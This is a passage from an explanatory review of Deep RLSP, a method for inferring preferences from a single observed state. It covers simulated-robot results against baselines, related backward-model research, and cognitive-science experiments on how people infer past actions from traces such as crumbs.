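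- *Waypoints* rewards the robot for resembling whichever of the sampled states it most resembles at the moment. AverageFeatures instead uses the average of all the sampled states. With one state the two methods are identical.
- *GAIL*, short for generative adversarial imitation learning, trains two networks against each other. One learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and the other learns to behave so that the first can't tell. GAIL received slightly more information than Deep RLSP, because for every sampled state it also got the action taken there and the state that followed.

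The table gives the average scores with a single state as input. The number after each ± is the standard error, which estimates how far an average of three runs is likely to be from the average of many runs.

| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 303 ± 299 | 6 ± 2 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| Cheetah, forward | 13,236 | 4,591 ± 2,073 | 6,466 ± 3,343 | −288 ± 55 |
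| Cheetah, backward | 13,361 | 5,730 ± 2,733 | 12,443 ± 645 | −335 ± 46 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 68 ± 8 | 99 ± 45 | 991 ± 9 |
| Hopper, a fall costs a penalty | 3,363 | 1,850 ± 634 | 2,537 ± 363 | 990 ± 9 |

The pendulum's average of 303 comes almost entirely from one run. The standard error across the three runs was 299, and because scores can't be negative, one run must have scored about 900 and the other two almost nothing. More states didn't help, since the averages for 10 and 50 states were 335 and 339, again with standard errors nearly as large.

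The version of Deep RLSP that weights backward runs by their similarity to a plausible start state was just as erratic. It averaged 6 with 1 state, 667 with 10 states and 5 with 50 states. GAIL solved the task every time from a single transition. Lindner and colleagues had also added an expert's balancing to the pendulum's training data, which gave Deep RLSP help that a robot in a new setting would not have.

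The hopper's two scores come from the same policies. In the usual version of the task, a run ends as soon as the hopper falls. Deep RLSP's hopper did hop, but it tended to fall over, so it had little time to collect points. GAIL's hopper stood still or toppled slowly, and standing for 1,000 steps earns about 1,000 points. When Lindner and colleagues replaced the early ending with a penalty, Deep RLSP scored higher than GAIL. Neither score is wrong, but the first alone would suggest that Deep RLSP had learned nothing about hopping.

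### Running can be inferred without a past

Only the comparison with AverageFeatures tests whether simulating the past helps, because AverageFeatures uses the same learned features without the simulation. The simulation showed no benefit on the running tasks. With one observed state, AverageFeatures reached 93% of the trained policy's score for running backwards, compared with 43% for Deep RLSP. For running forwards, the standard errors are too large to show which method is better.

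Deep RLSP was more consistent with additional states. With ten states, its forward score rose to 6,917 and the standard error fell from 2,073 to 421. AverageFeatures scored 6,245 ± 2,352, so there was still no clear difference between the two methods. The difference in running backwards became clearer, with AverageFeatures scoring 12,829 ± 651 and Deep RLSP 7,917 ± 249. In the hopper task with a penalty, both methods also came close to the trained hopper's score when given ten states, at 2,998 and 3,103.

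The result makes sense because a state includes speeds. Nine of the 17 numbers that describe the cheetah are speeds, and one of these, its body's forward speed, is nearly the same as the true reward. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the speeds make the task easier than it sounds.

Suppose the only two features were forward speed and the angle of the front leg, with values of 13 and 0.5 in the snapshot. AverageFeatures would make an extra unit of speed worth 26 times as much as an extra unit of leg angle, and the robot would learn to run. A snapshot of a cheetah running backwards has a speed of about −13, so the same rule would reward running backwards. Averaging several states from a stride also works, since the leg angles vary around their average while the speed stays much the same.

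The pendulum shows why this doesn't always work. When the pole is balanced, its tilt and speed are both close to zero, so a snapshot gives AverageFeatures almost nothing to reward. If the pole leans slightly left, the method rewards leaning left, and the pole falls. The tests used features from an autoencoder rather than raw tilt and speed, but this is a plausible reason for AverageFeatures' score of 6.

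Waypoints did badly at running even with ten states, averaging −10 for running forwards. This may be because it lets the robot settle for whichever sampled pose is easiest to resemble, and the robot can hold a pose without running.

The cheetah's running is poor evidence for simulating the past, since AverageFeatures could also have produced it. It does show that a single state can replace much human feedback when it includes speeds. Lindner and colleagues note that an earlier method needed 750 human comparisons of video clips to teach the cheetah to run forwards. However, the single state came from a policy already trained on the true reward.

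### Balancing and jumping

Better evidence comes from behaviour that a single speed can't describe. Lindner and colleagues generated such behaviour with DADS, an algorithm that discovers varied skills for a simulated robot without a reward. They discarded the skills that were forms of running, which left two. In one, the cheetah balances on its front leg and moves slowly forwards. In the other, it travels in big leaps.

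They again sampled 1, 10 or 50 states and compared the learned policies with the originals:

| Input | Deep RLSP | GAIL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing, 1 state | Balances on the front leg and moves slowly forwards, with some falls | Balances on the front leg and head, and hardly moves forwards |
| Balancing, 10 or 50 states | Much the same as with one | No longer resembles balancing |
| Jumping, 1 state | Hops erratically | Hardly moves, and mostly stays on the ground |
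| Jumping, 10 states | Makes slightly bigger jumps | Much the same as with one |
| Jumping, 50 states | Resembles the original fairly closely | Hops forwards, a little more smoothly than Deep RLSP |

AverageFeatures and Waypoints produced nothing like either skill. This is the best evidence from the simulated robots that simulating the past helps, since Deep RLSP received no more information about the skills than the other two methods.

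An example suggests how simulating the past could help. Suppose the balancing cheetah's body is tipped forwards by 1.2 radians in the snapshot. AverageFeatures rewards tipping linearly, so tipping by 2.4 radians earns twice as much, even though the cheetah has fallen over by then. Deep RLSP may start with a similar reward, in which case its forward runs will tip too far. But its backward runs start from the snapshot and stay near 1.2 radians if the inverse models are accurate. The gradient therefore lowers the weight on tipping and adjusts the other weights until the two sets of runs look alike.

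The difference between the two skills also fits the idea behind the method. A balancing cheetah has low joint speeds, so it is probably not halfway through a flip, and few other behaviours would leave it in that position. A cheetah in mid-air at high speed could be in the middle of many different jumps. Lindner and colleagues suggest this is why balancing needed only one state and jumping needed more.

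Even the balancing was far from perfect. The cheetah sometimes dropped back onto its feet, fell on its back, or touched the ground with its head. Lindner and colleagues suspect that the short horizon is the cause. Deep RLSP simulates at most ten steps of the past, so the reward it infers may keep the cheetah balanced for ten steps but not for a hundred.

Balancing and leaping can't be scored because nobody has a true reward for either skill. Lindner and colleagues instead watched videos of the policies and judged them by eye. They also tried a more objective test with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell one kind of behaviour from another, but the results were inconclusive. The people who designed Deep RLSP were therefore also the ones who judged that it imitated these skills and that AverageFeatures did not. They published the videos so others can check, and the difference between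 those two methods was apparently large. Deep RLSP and GAIL were much closer, and an independent viewer might reasonably rank them differently on jumping.

### Skills that got worse with more training

Both skills got worse when Lindner and colleagues optimised the inferred reward harder. If the reward had described balancing correctly, a better-trained policy should have balanced at least as well. This suggests that the good behaviour depended partly on stopping training early, before the policy was able to exploit errors in the reward.

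Deep RLSP's learning method could easily lead to such mistakes. The gradient compares the backward runs with the forward runs of the *current* policy, so it corrects only errors that this policy makes. Suppose the inferred reward gives a high value to lying on the head with one leg in the air. If no policy found that position during learning, it never appeared in a forward run, so the gradient never lowered its value. A policy trained for longer afterwards may well find it.

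This matters because the method is supposed to produce a reward, not just a policy, and a household robot might plan better than Alice did. A reward that works only when optimized weakly is unsafe to give to a more capable robot.

Running seems to have been less affected. The cheetah's scores come from policies that trained longer on the inferred reward, and those policies still ran. A reward for speed is hard to exploit, since the easiest way for the cheetah to go fast is to run. Balancing, however, requires several quantities to stay within narrow ranges, which is hard to express with a reward that is linear in the features.

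### A running body is not a tidy room

Lindner and colleagues introduce their method with a room that contains an elaborate house of cards. Like the intact vase or the basket of apples, the house of cards is a lasting effect of someone's effort.

The state of a cheetah in mid-stride shows what its body is doing at that moment, and it soon changes. The robot only needs to infer what happened over the past few timesteps, rather than what someone did last week, and the joint speeds already provide much of that information.

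The sampled states also don't quite fit the algorithm's assumptions. As with the moving boxes, RLSP treats the observed state as the end of a plan, but the trained cheetah was going to keep running. This makes little difference for steady running, because one stride is much like the next. It would matter for a skill with a beginning and an end, because RLSP could treat a state from the middle as the goal.

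The "human" and the "robot" shared one simulated body, so the robot could directly use the policy that explained the snapshot. A household robot has wheels or a gripper instead of Alice's legs and hands, so it would have to infer her reward based on what she can do, then make a new plan based on what it can do itself. The inferred reward would have to be correct even in situations her body never got into, and the MuJoCo experiments did not test this.

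The simulated robots received no instruction, unlike Alice's robot in the vase room, which has one that the snapshot helps to complete. The MuJoCo tests measure only whether a robot can copy a behaviour. Lindner and colleagues say that they focused on imitation and leave safety constraints such as "don't break the vase" to future work. Deep RLSP's only evidence on side effects therefore comes from the gridworlds, where people had chosen the features by hand.

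### Work after 2021

These results are more than five years old and come from small networks with three runs per test, so they are a poor guide to what the same idea could achieve with current models. Nobody appears to have tested this, since there is no published repeat of the pendulum, cheetah or hopper tests with a single state. The code is public in HumanCompatibleAI's *deep-rlsp* (2021), but its last recorded change was on 4 May 2021, the day after the paper's final revision.

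Other researchers have used learned backward models to train policies for goals that are already known, whereas Deep RLSP has to infer the goal. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination* (2021) applies these models to recorded experience. If the data contain one path to a goal, a backward model can start from a state on that path and generate steps that could have led there. The robot trains on both the generated and recorded steps, so it learns to reach the goal from more places.

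*Backward Learning for Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2023) is closer to Deep RLSP in that it starts from a desired state and uses no reward. A backward world model generates paths that lead to that state, a graph search refines them, and a policy learns to imitate the refined paths. But the method treats the state as a goal to reach and doesn't infer why someone would want it. A robot that treated a snapshot of Alice's living room as its goal would try to put everything back where it was, including the newspaper.

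*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea most directly. It also samples pasts backwards from a single state, but it does so to model how people infer which goal someone was pursuing. The method drops two of RLSP's assumptions that fit the cheetah badly. The snapshot can come from anywhere along the person's path, not just the end, and the past can have any length.

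To avoid choosing a horizon, the algorithm uses a technique from computer graphics called *Russian roulette*. After each backward step, it decides at random whether to continue. It gives more weight to the paths that survive, to make up for those it cut short. For example, if a path has a 10% chance of ending at each step, one that survives a step counts for 1/0.9, or about 1.11 times as much. On average, the result is the same as if no path had been cut short.

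This could also help with a vase that has been intact for months, since no one would have to decide in advance how far back to look. It would not remove the errors that build up when a learned model runs backwards, which are why Deep RLSP stopped at ten steps. Chandra and colleagues avoid these errors by using known dynamics, mostly in gridworlds and a world of lettered blocks. They also consider a list of possible goals one by one, while Deep RLSP searches over weights for 30 learned features. They tried one continuous domain with simulated physics but did not rerun Deep RLSP's tests, so it is still unknown whether a longer simulated past would steady the balancing cheetah.

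## Whether people reconstruct the past in the same way

Chandra and colleagues built their algorithm to model people, and RLSP's designers also appeal to how people think. Lindner and colleagues ask us to imagine walking into a room with an elaborate house of cards. We would immediately take care not to knock it down, though nobody had told us to. They argue that neither experience nor evolution can explain this, since we have presumably never been in such a situation and our ancestors didn't come across giant houses of cards. Their explanation is that cards don't stack themselves, so someone put in a lot of effort, and they would only do that if they cared about the result.

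According to a footnote, some people might want to knock the cards down. Even they would know that this counted as destruction, so they would have inferred what the builder wanted without wanting it themselves.

The argument rules out experience as an explanation too quickly. Most adults know what a house of cards is and have learned to be careful around things that look fragile and elaborate. Someone who has learned this would walk around the cards without thinking about who built them. We need experiments in which the two explanations predict different answers, and the closest ones use cookie crumbs.

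### Crumbs on the floor

In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022) showed 40 people pictures of 23 small rooms, each a grid of seven by seven squares. Three corners were possible goals, labelled A, B and C. Each room had up to three doors, and some had walls inside. A pile of crumbs showed that someone had been there. Participants used sliders to say which corner the person was heading for and, if the room had more than one door, which one they had entered through.

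The researchers' model considers every path τ that a person might have taken from door $d$ to goal $g$:

$$p(\text{scene} \mid d, g) = \sum_{\tau} p(\text{scene} \mid \tau)\; p(\tau \mid d, g).$$

The last factor comes from a planner that penalizes each step by 1 and strongly prefers efficient paths. In the factor before it, crumbs are equally likely to land anywhere along the path, so its value is $1/n$ for a path of $n$ steps that crosses the crumbs and zero for a path that doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each door and goal.

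Suppose a room has one door. The shortest path to A takes 6 steps and crosses the crumbs. The shortest paths to C take 10 steps, and the person has a 50% chance of choosing one that crosses the crumbs. No sensible path to B crosses them. The likelihoods are 1/6 for A, 1/20 for C and zero for B, so the model assigns a probability of 77% to A and 23% to C.

People's average answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the model's, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The model's answers were also uncertain in the rooms where people were unsure. Lopez-Brau and colleagues had fixed the model's settings and registered its predictions before collecting any data, so they could not have tuned it to people's answers.

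They compared it with a regression that predicted people's choice of goal from distances, such as how far the crumbs were from each corner. The regression's predictions correlated with people's answers at only 0.49. This comparison somewhat favours the reconstruction model, because the regression learned only which goal people thought most likely in each room, and not how confident they were. It also had only 22 other rooms to learn from when predicting each room.

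The instructions also helped participants' judgments match the model's, because they stated the model's assumptions that the person was equally likely to use any door and would go directly to one goal. The result therefore shows that people can reason this way about a small room when they know the rules, but it is weaker evidence that they make the same assumptions when they look at someone's kitchen.

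In a second version, 160 people saw a record of the person's nine previous visits. If two of those visits had been to A, one to B and six to C, using those frequencies as the prior would lower the 77% for A in the example to 53%. People combined the record with the crumbs much as the model did, with a correlation of 0.91.

Lopez-Brau and colleagues then asked 40 people to draw the path they thought the person had taken. The goals and doors in these drawings predicted the first group's slider answers with a correlation of 0.89. The researchers take this as evidence that people work out the goal by reconstructing the path. But people could also have decided on the goal first and then drawn a path to it, since the task required a path that began at a door, crossed the crumbs and ended at a goal.

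### The same sum with a different unknown

The crumb model's sum would have the same form as RLSP's likelihood if its first factor were 1 for paths that end in the observed state and 0 for all others. Both are versions of Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's likelihood for summaries of behaviour. The summary is one square on the path in the crumb model and the last state of the trajectory in RLSP.

| | Crumb model | RLSP |
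| --- | --- | --- |
| Seen | The room and a pile of crumbs | The complete final state |
| Hidden | The path, the door and the goal | The earlier states and actions, the reward weights, and sometimes the start state |
| Known | The layout, the three possible goals and how crumbs fall | The dynamics, the features and the horizon |
| Inferred | A probability for each door and goal | One best-fitting weight for each feature |

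Shah and colleagues infer a full reward, which includes how much effort a goal is worth to someone and what they would avoid on the way. A robot can't work these out just from knowing that the visitor was heading for A. In the crumb experiments, people chose among at most nine combinations of door and goal, which is much easier than finding the right reward weights.

The list of possible goals also keeps participants from making a mistake that RLSP might make. If RLSP's features included both "reached A" and "crumbs near A", it would split the credit between them, as it did with the door and the carpet, and infer that the visitor partly wanted crumbs on the floor. People would presumably find that silly, but the experiment can't show this because none of the sliders offered it as an answer. The experimenters supplied the goals, just as RLSP's designers supplied the features, so the results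 don't explain how people know which properties of a room matter.

The two models also differ in how carefully the simulated person chooses. In the crumb model, a step in the wrong direction adds two steps to the path, and the odds against taking it are about 600,000 to 1. With the same penalty per step, the odds would be about 7 to 1 under RLSP's version of Boltzmann rationality. The paths people drew were inefficient more often than the crumb model predicted, so it may overstate how carefully people choose.

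Both models require knowledge of how people act and of how actions leave traces. Having both kinds may not be enough without the ability to combine them. Lopez-Brau and colleagues point to vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for different predators but don't infer from a python's tracks that a python is hiding nearby. Even monkeys that have seen a python make such tracks seem not to infer this.

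### One visitor or two

RLSP assumes that a single person shaped the room. To find out whether people can tell when this assumption is wrong, Lopez-Brau and colleagues showed 15 rooms with two piles of crumbs to another 40 people and asked them whether one person or two had been there.

One visitor could have left both piles of crumbs if a sensible path from a door to a goal crosses both. Otherwise, there were probably two visitors. In less clear cases, the model adds up the probabilities of all the single paths that could explain the crumbs and compares the total with the total for pairs of paths.

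The model's correlation with people's answers was 0.76, compared with 0.19 for a regression on distances. With only 15 rooms, the first figure is quite uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.91). The model and the participants differed most in rooms where one answer was probable but not certain. Lopez-Brau and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to weigh the two sets of paths precisely.

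So people can sometimes tell from the traces how many visitors there were, at least when they know there were one or two. The same inference would only partly help a robot in a shared home. Two piles of crumbs can reveal two visitors if no single person would have taken a route past both, but a thermostat set to 20 degrees doesn't show that Alice and Ben compromised on that temperature.

### Simulation or a shortcut

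Later experiments with crumbs make it less clear that people simulate paths at all. In *Leave a trace*, Teo, Wu and colleagues asked 100 people which of two flatmates had taken a snack from the fridge, based on where crumbs had fallen on the way back. Half the participants judged flatmates who were simply getting a snack, and half judged flatmates stealing one and trying not to leave evidence.

In the innocent case, a model that simulated efficient paths had a correlation of 0.97 with people's answers. The correlation was 0.94 for a model that treated all paths as equally likely, however roundabout, and 0.95 for a regression on four distances, such as how far the crumbs were from each flatmate. Assuming that people walk efficiently therefore barely improved the match with people's answers in these apartments. People could probably often answer just by noticing whose room was closer to the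 crumbs.

The regression had an advantage over the equal-paths model because the researchers fitted it directly to the answers. They also replaced the simulated paths with paths that other participants had drawn. The correlation fell to 0.78, though this should have worked well if people judge by imagining realistic paths. Teo and colleagues think the drawn paths covered too few squares, partly because people avoid zigzags. They recommend tests in rooms where distance is a poor guide.

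When the flatmates might be deceptive, people's answers moved about 10 points closer to "uncertain" on a scale where complete certainty was 50. This is sensible when someone may have staged the evidence. RLSP doesn't account for deception, and would treat Ben's setting of 26 degrees as genuine. Here too, though, the regression on distances fitted people's answers better than the model that simulated deception.

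Evidence for causal reasoning is better when a simple rule would give the wrong answer. In *Children use inverse planning to detect social transmission in design of artifacts*, 52 children aged seven to nine judged whether one of two identical designs was copied from the other. A rule based on similarity would give the same answer for every identical pair, but the children inferred copying less often when the design was efficient, since two people could easily have come up with it separately. RLSP discounts dust on a vase for a similar reason.

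Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) review this research and report the same pattern for order. From infancy, people associate order with someone having created it, but the association can disappear or reverse if gravity could have produced the arrangement. The review concludes that people combine causal reasoning with quicker associations. Someone who sees a messy room may think "disorganized" without working out what the occupant did. People may also work out what an object means once and then remember the answer. They could therefore be cautious around a house of cards because they reason about how it was built, because they rely on an association or memory, or both.

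In *Inferring the social meaning of objects with intuitive physics*, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger come closer to the idea of something that others should leave alone. They found that people can work out what an unfamiliar object is meant to communicate from how much it hinders others. For example, a rope that is easy to step over can still mean "keep out". But unlike someone who puts up a rope for others to see, the builder of a house of cards may not have been thinking about visitors.

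People also use traces to infer what someone *knew*. In *The Signature of All Things*, Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger found that children aged four to six could match a person's state of mind to a still picture. In one picture, some of a dresser's drawers are open and others are closed, which suggests that the person was searching and didn't know where to look. RLSP assumes that Alice knows everything about her surroundings, so it can't explain the open drawers by her ignorance and might infer that she likes them open.

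### How often people are right

A correlation between people and a model shows that they agree, but both could be wrong. The crumb rooms had no real visitor, so there was no true goal to check the answers against. In *Whodunnit?*, Wu, Brockbank and colleagues generated the evidence from the actions of one of two simulated residents, so each question had a correct answer. Across 20 household scenes, 90 participants judged which resident had taken a snack or watched television. They saw the room afterwards, heard a recording of footsteps and doors, or got both.

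People averaged about 61 with one kind of evidence and 69 with both, on a scale where 50 meant undecided and 100 meant certain and correct. Some scenes were ambiguous, so nobody could have scored 100 overall. A simulation model predicted how accurate people would be in each scene, with a correlation of 0.87.

In one scene, the crumbs were near one resident's room, but the recording revealed a long walk back from the fridge. People who heard only the recording did better than those who also saw the crumbs. A model of human judgement should reproduce mistakes like theirs, but a household robot should avoid them, so evidence that people reason as RLSP does would not be enough to show that RLSP infers the right preferences.

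The best-known test with real rooms is *A room with a cue* (2002), in which observers judged people's personalities from their offices or bedrooms alone. The researchers compared these judgements with ratings of the same traits by the occupants and people who knew them. Observers tended to agree with each other and were partly right, though this varied between traits. Lopez-Brau and colleagues note that such judgements also rely on stereotypes, which their model leaves out. Even if a robot correctly judged Bob to be untidy, it couldn't infer from that whether he wanted his room cleaned.

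The small scenes also avoid most of the computational difficulty. For each crumb room, the model sampled 1,000 combinations of door and goal and 1,000 paths. Wu and colleagues simulated each resident forwards and counted how often the result matched the evidence, a method that would not work for the simulated cheetah. Lopez-Brau and colleagues say their model could not yet handle a case like a chewed pencil on a desk, because it would have to include how anxiety leads to chewing. They also say their results describe what people infer and do not imply that people run thousands of simulations to infer it.

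People may need far fewer simulations. In *Multimodal inference through mental simulation*, Beller, Xu and colleagues studied a purely physical version of the problem, in which a ball falls through one of three holes into a box of obstacles. Participants saw where the ball landed, heard it bounce, or both, and had to say which hole it came from. A model that concentrated its simulations on the most promising holes matched participants' answers and eye movements.

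A robot could save effort in the same way by simulating only the most likely pasts. But these participants had just three possibilities to consider, while an observer in a home would have to think of the possible causes before deciding which ones to simulate. The participants' grasp of physics was also imperfect. When they predicted where the ball would land in a related task, they tended to underestimate how far it would travel after hitting an obstacle.
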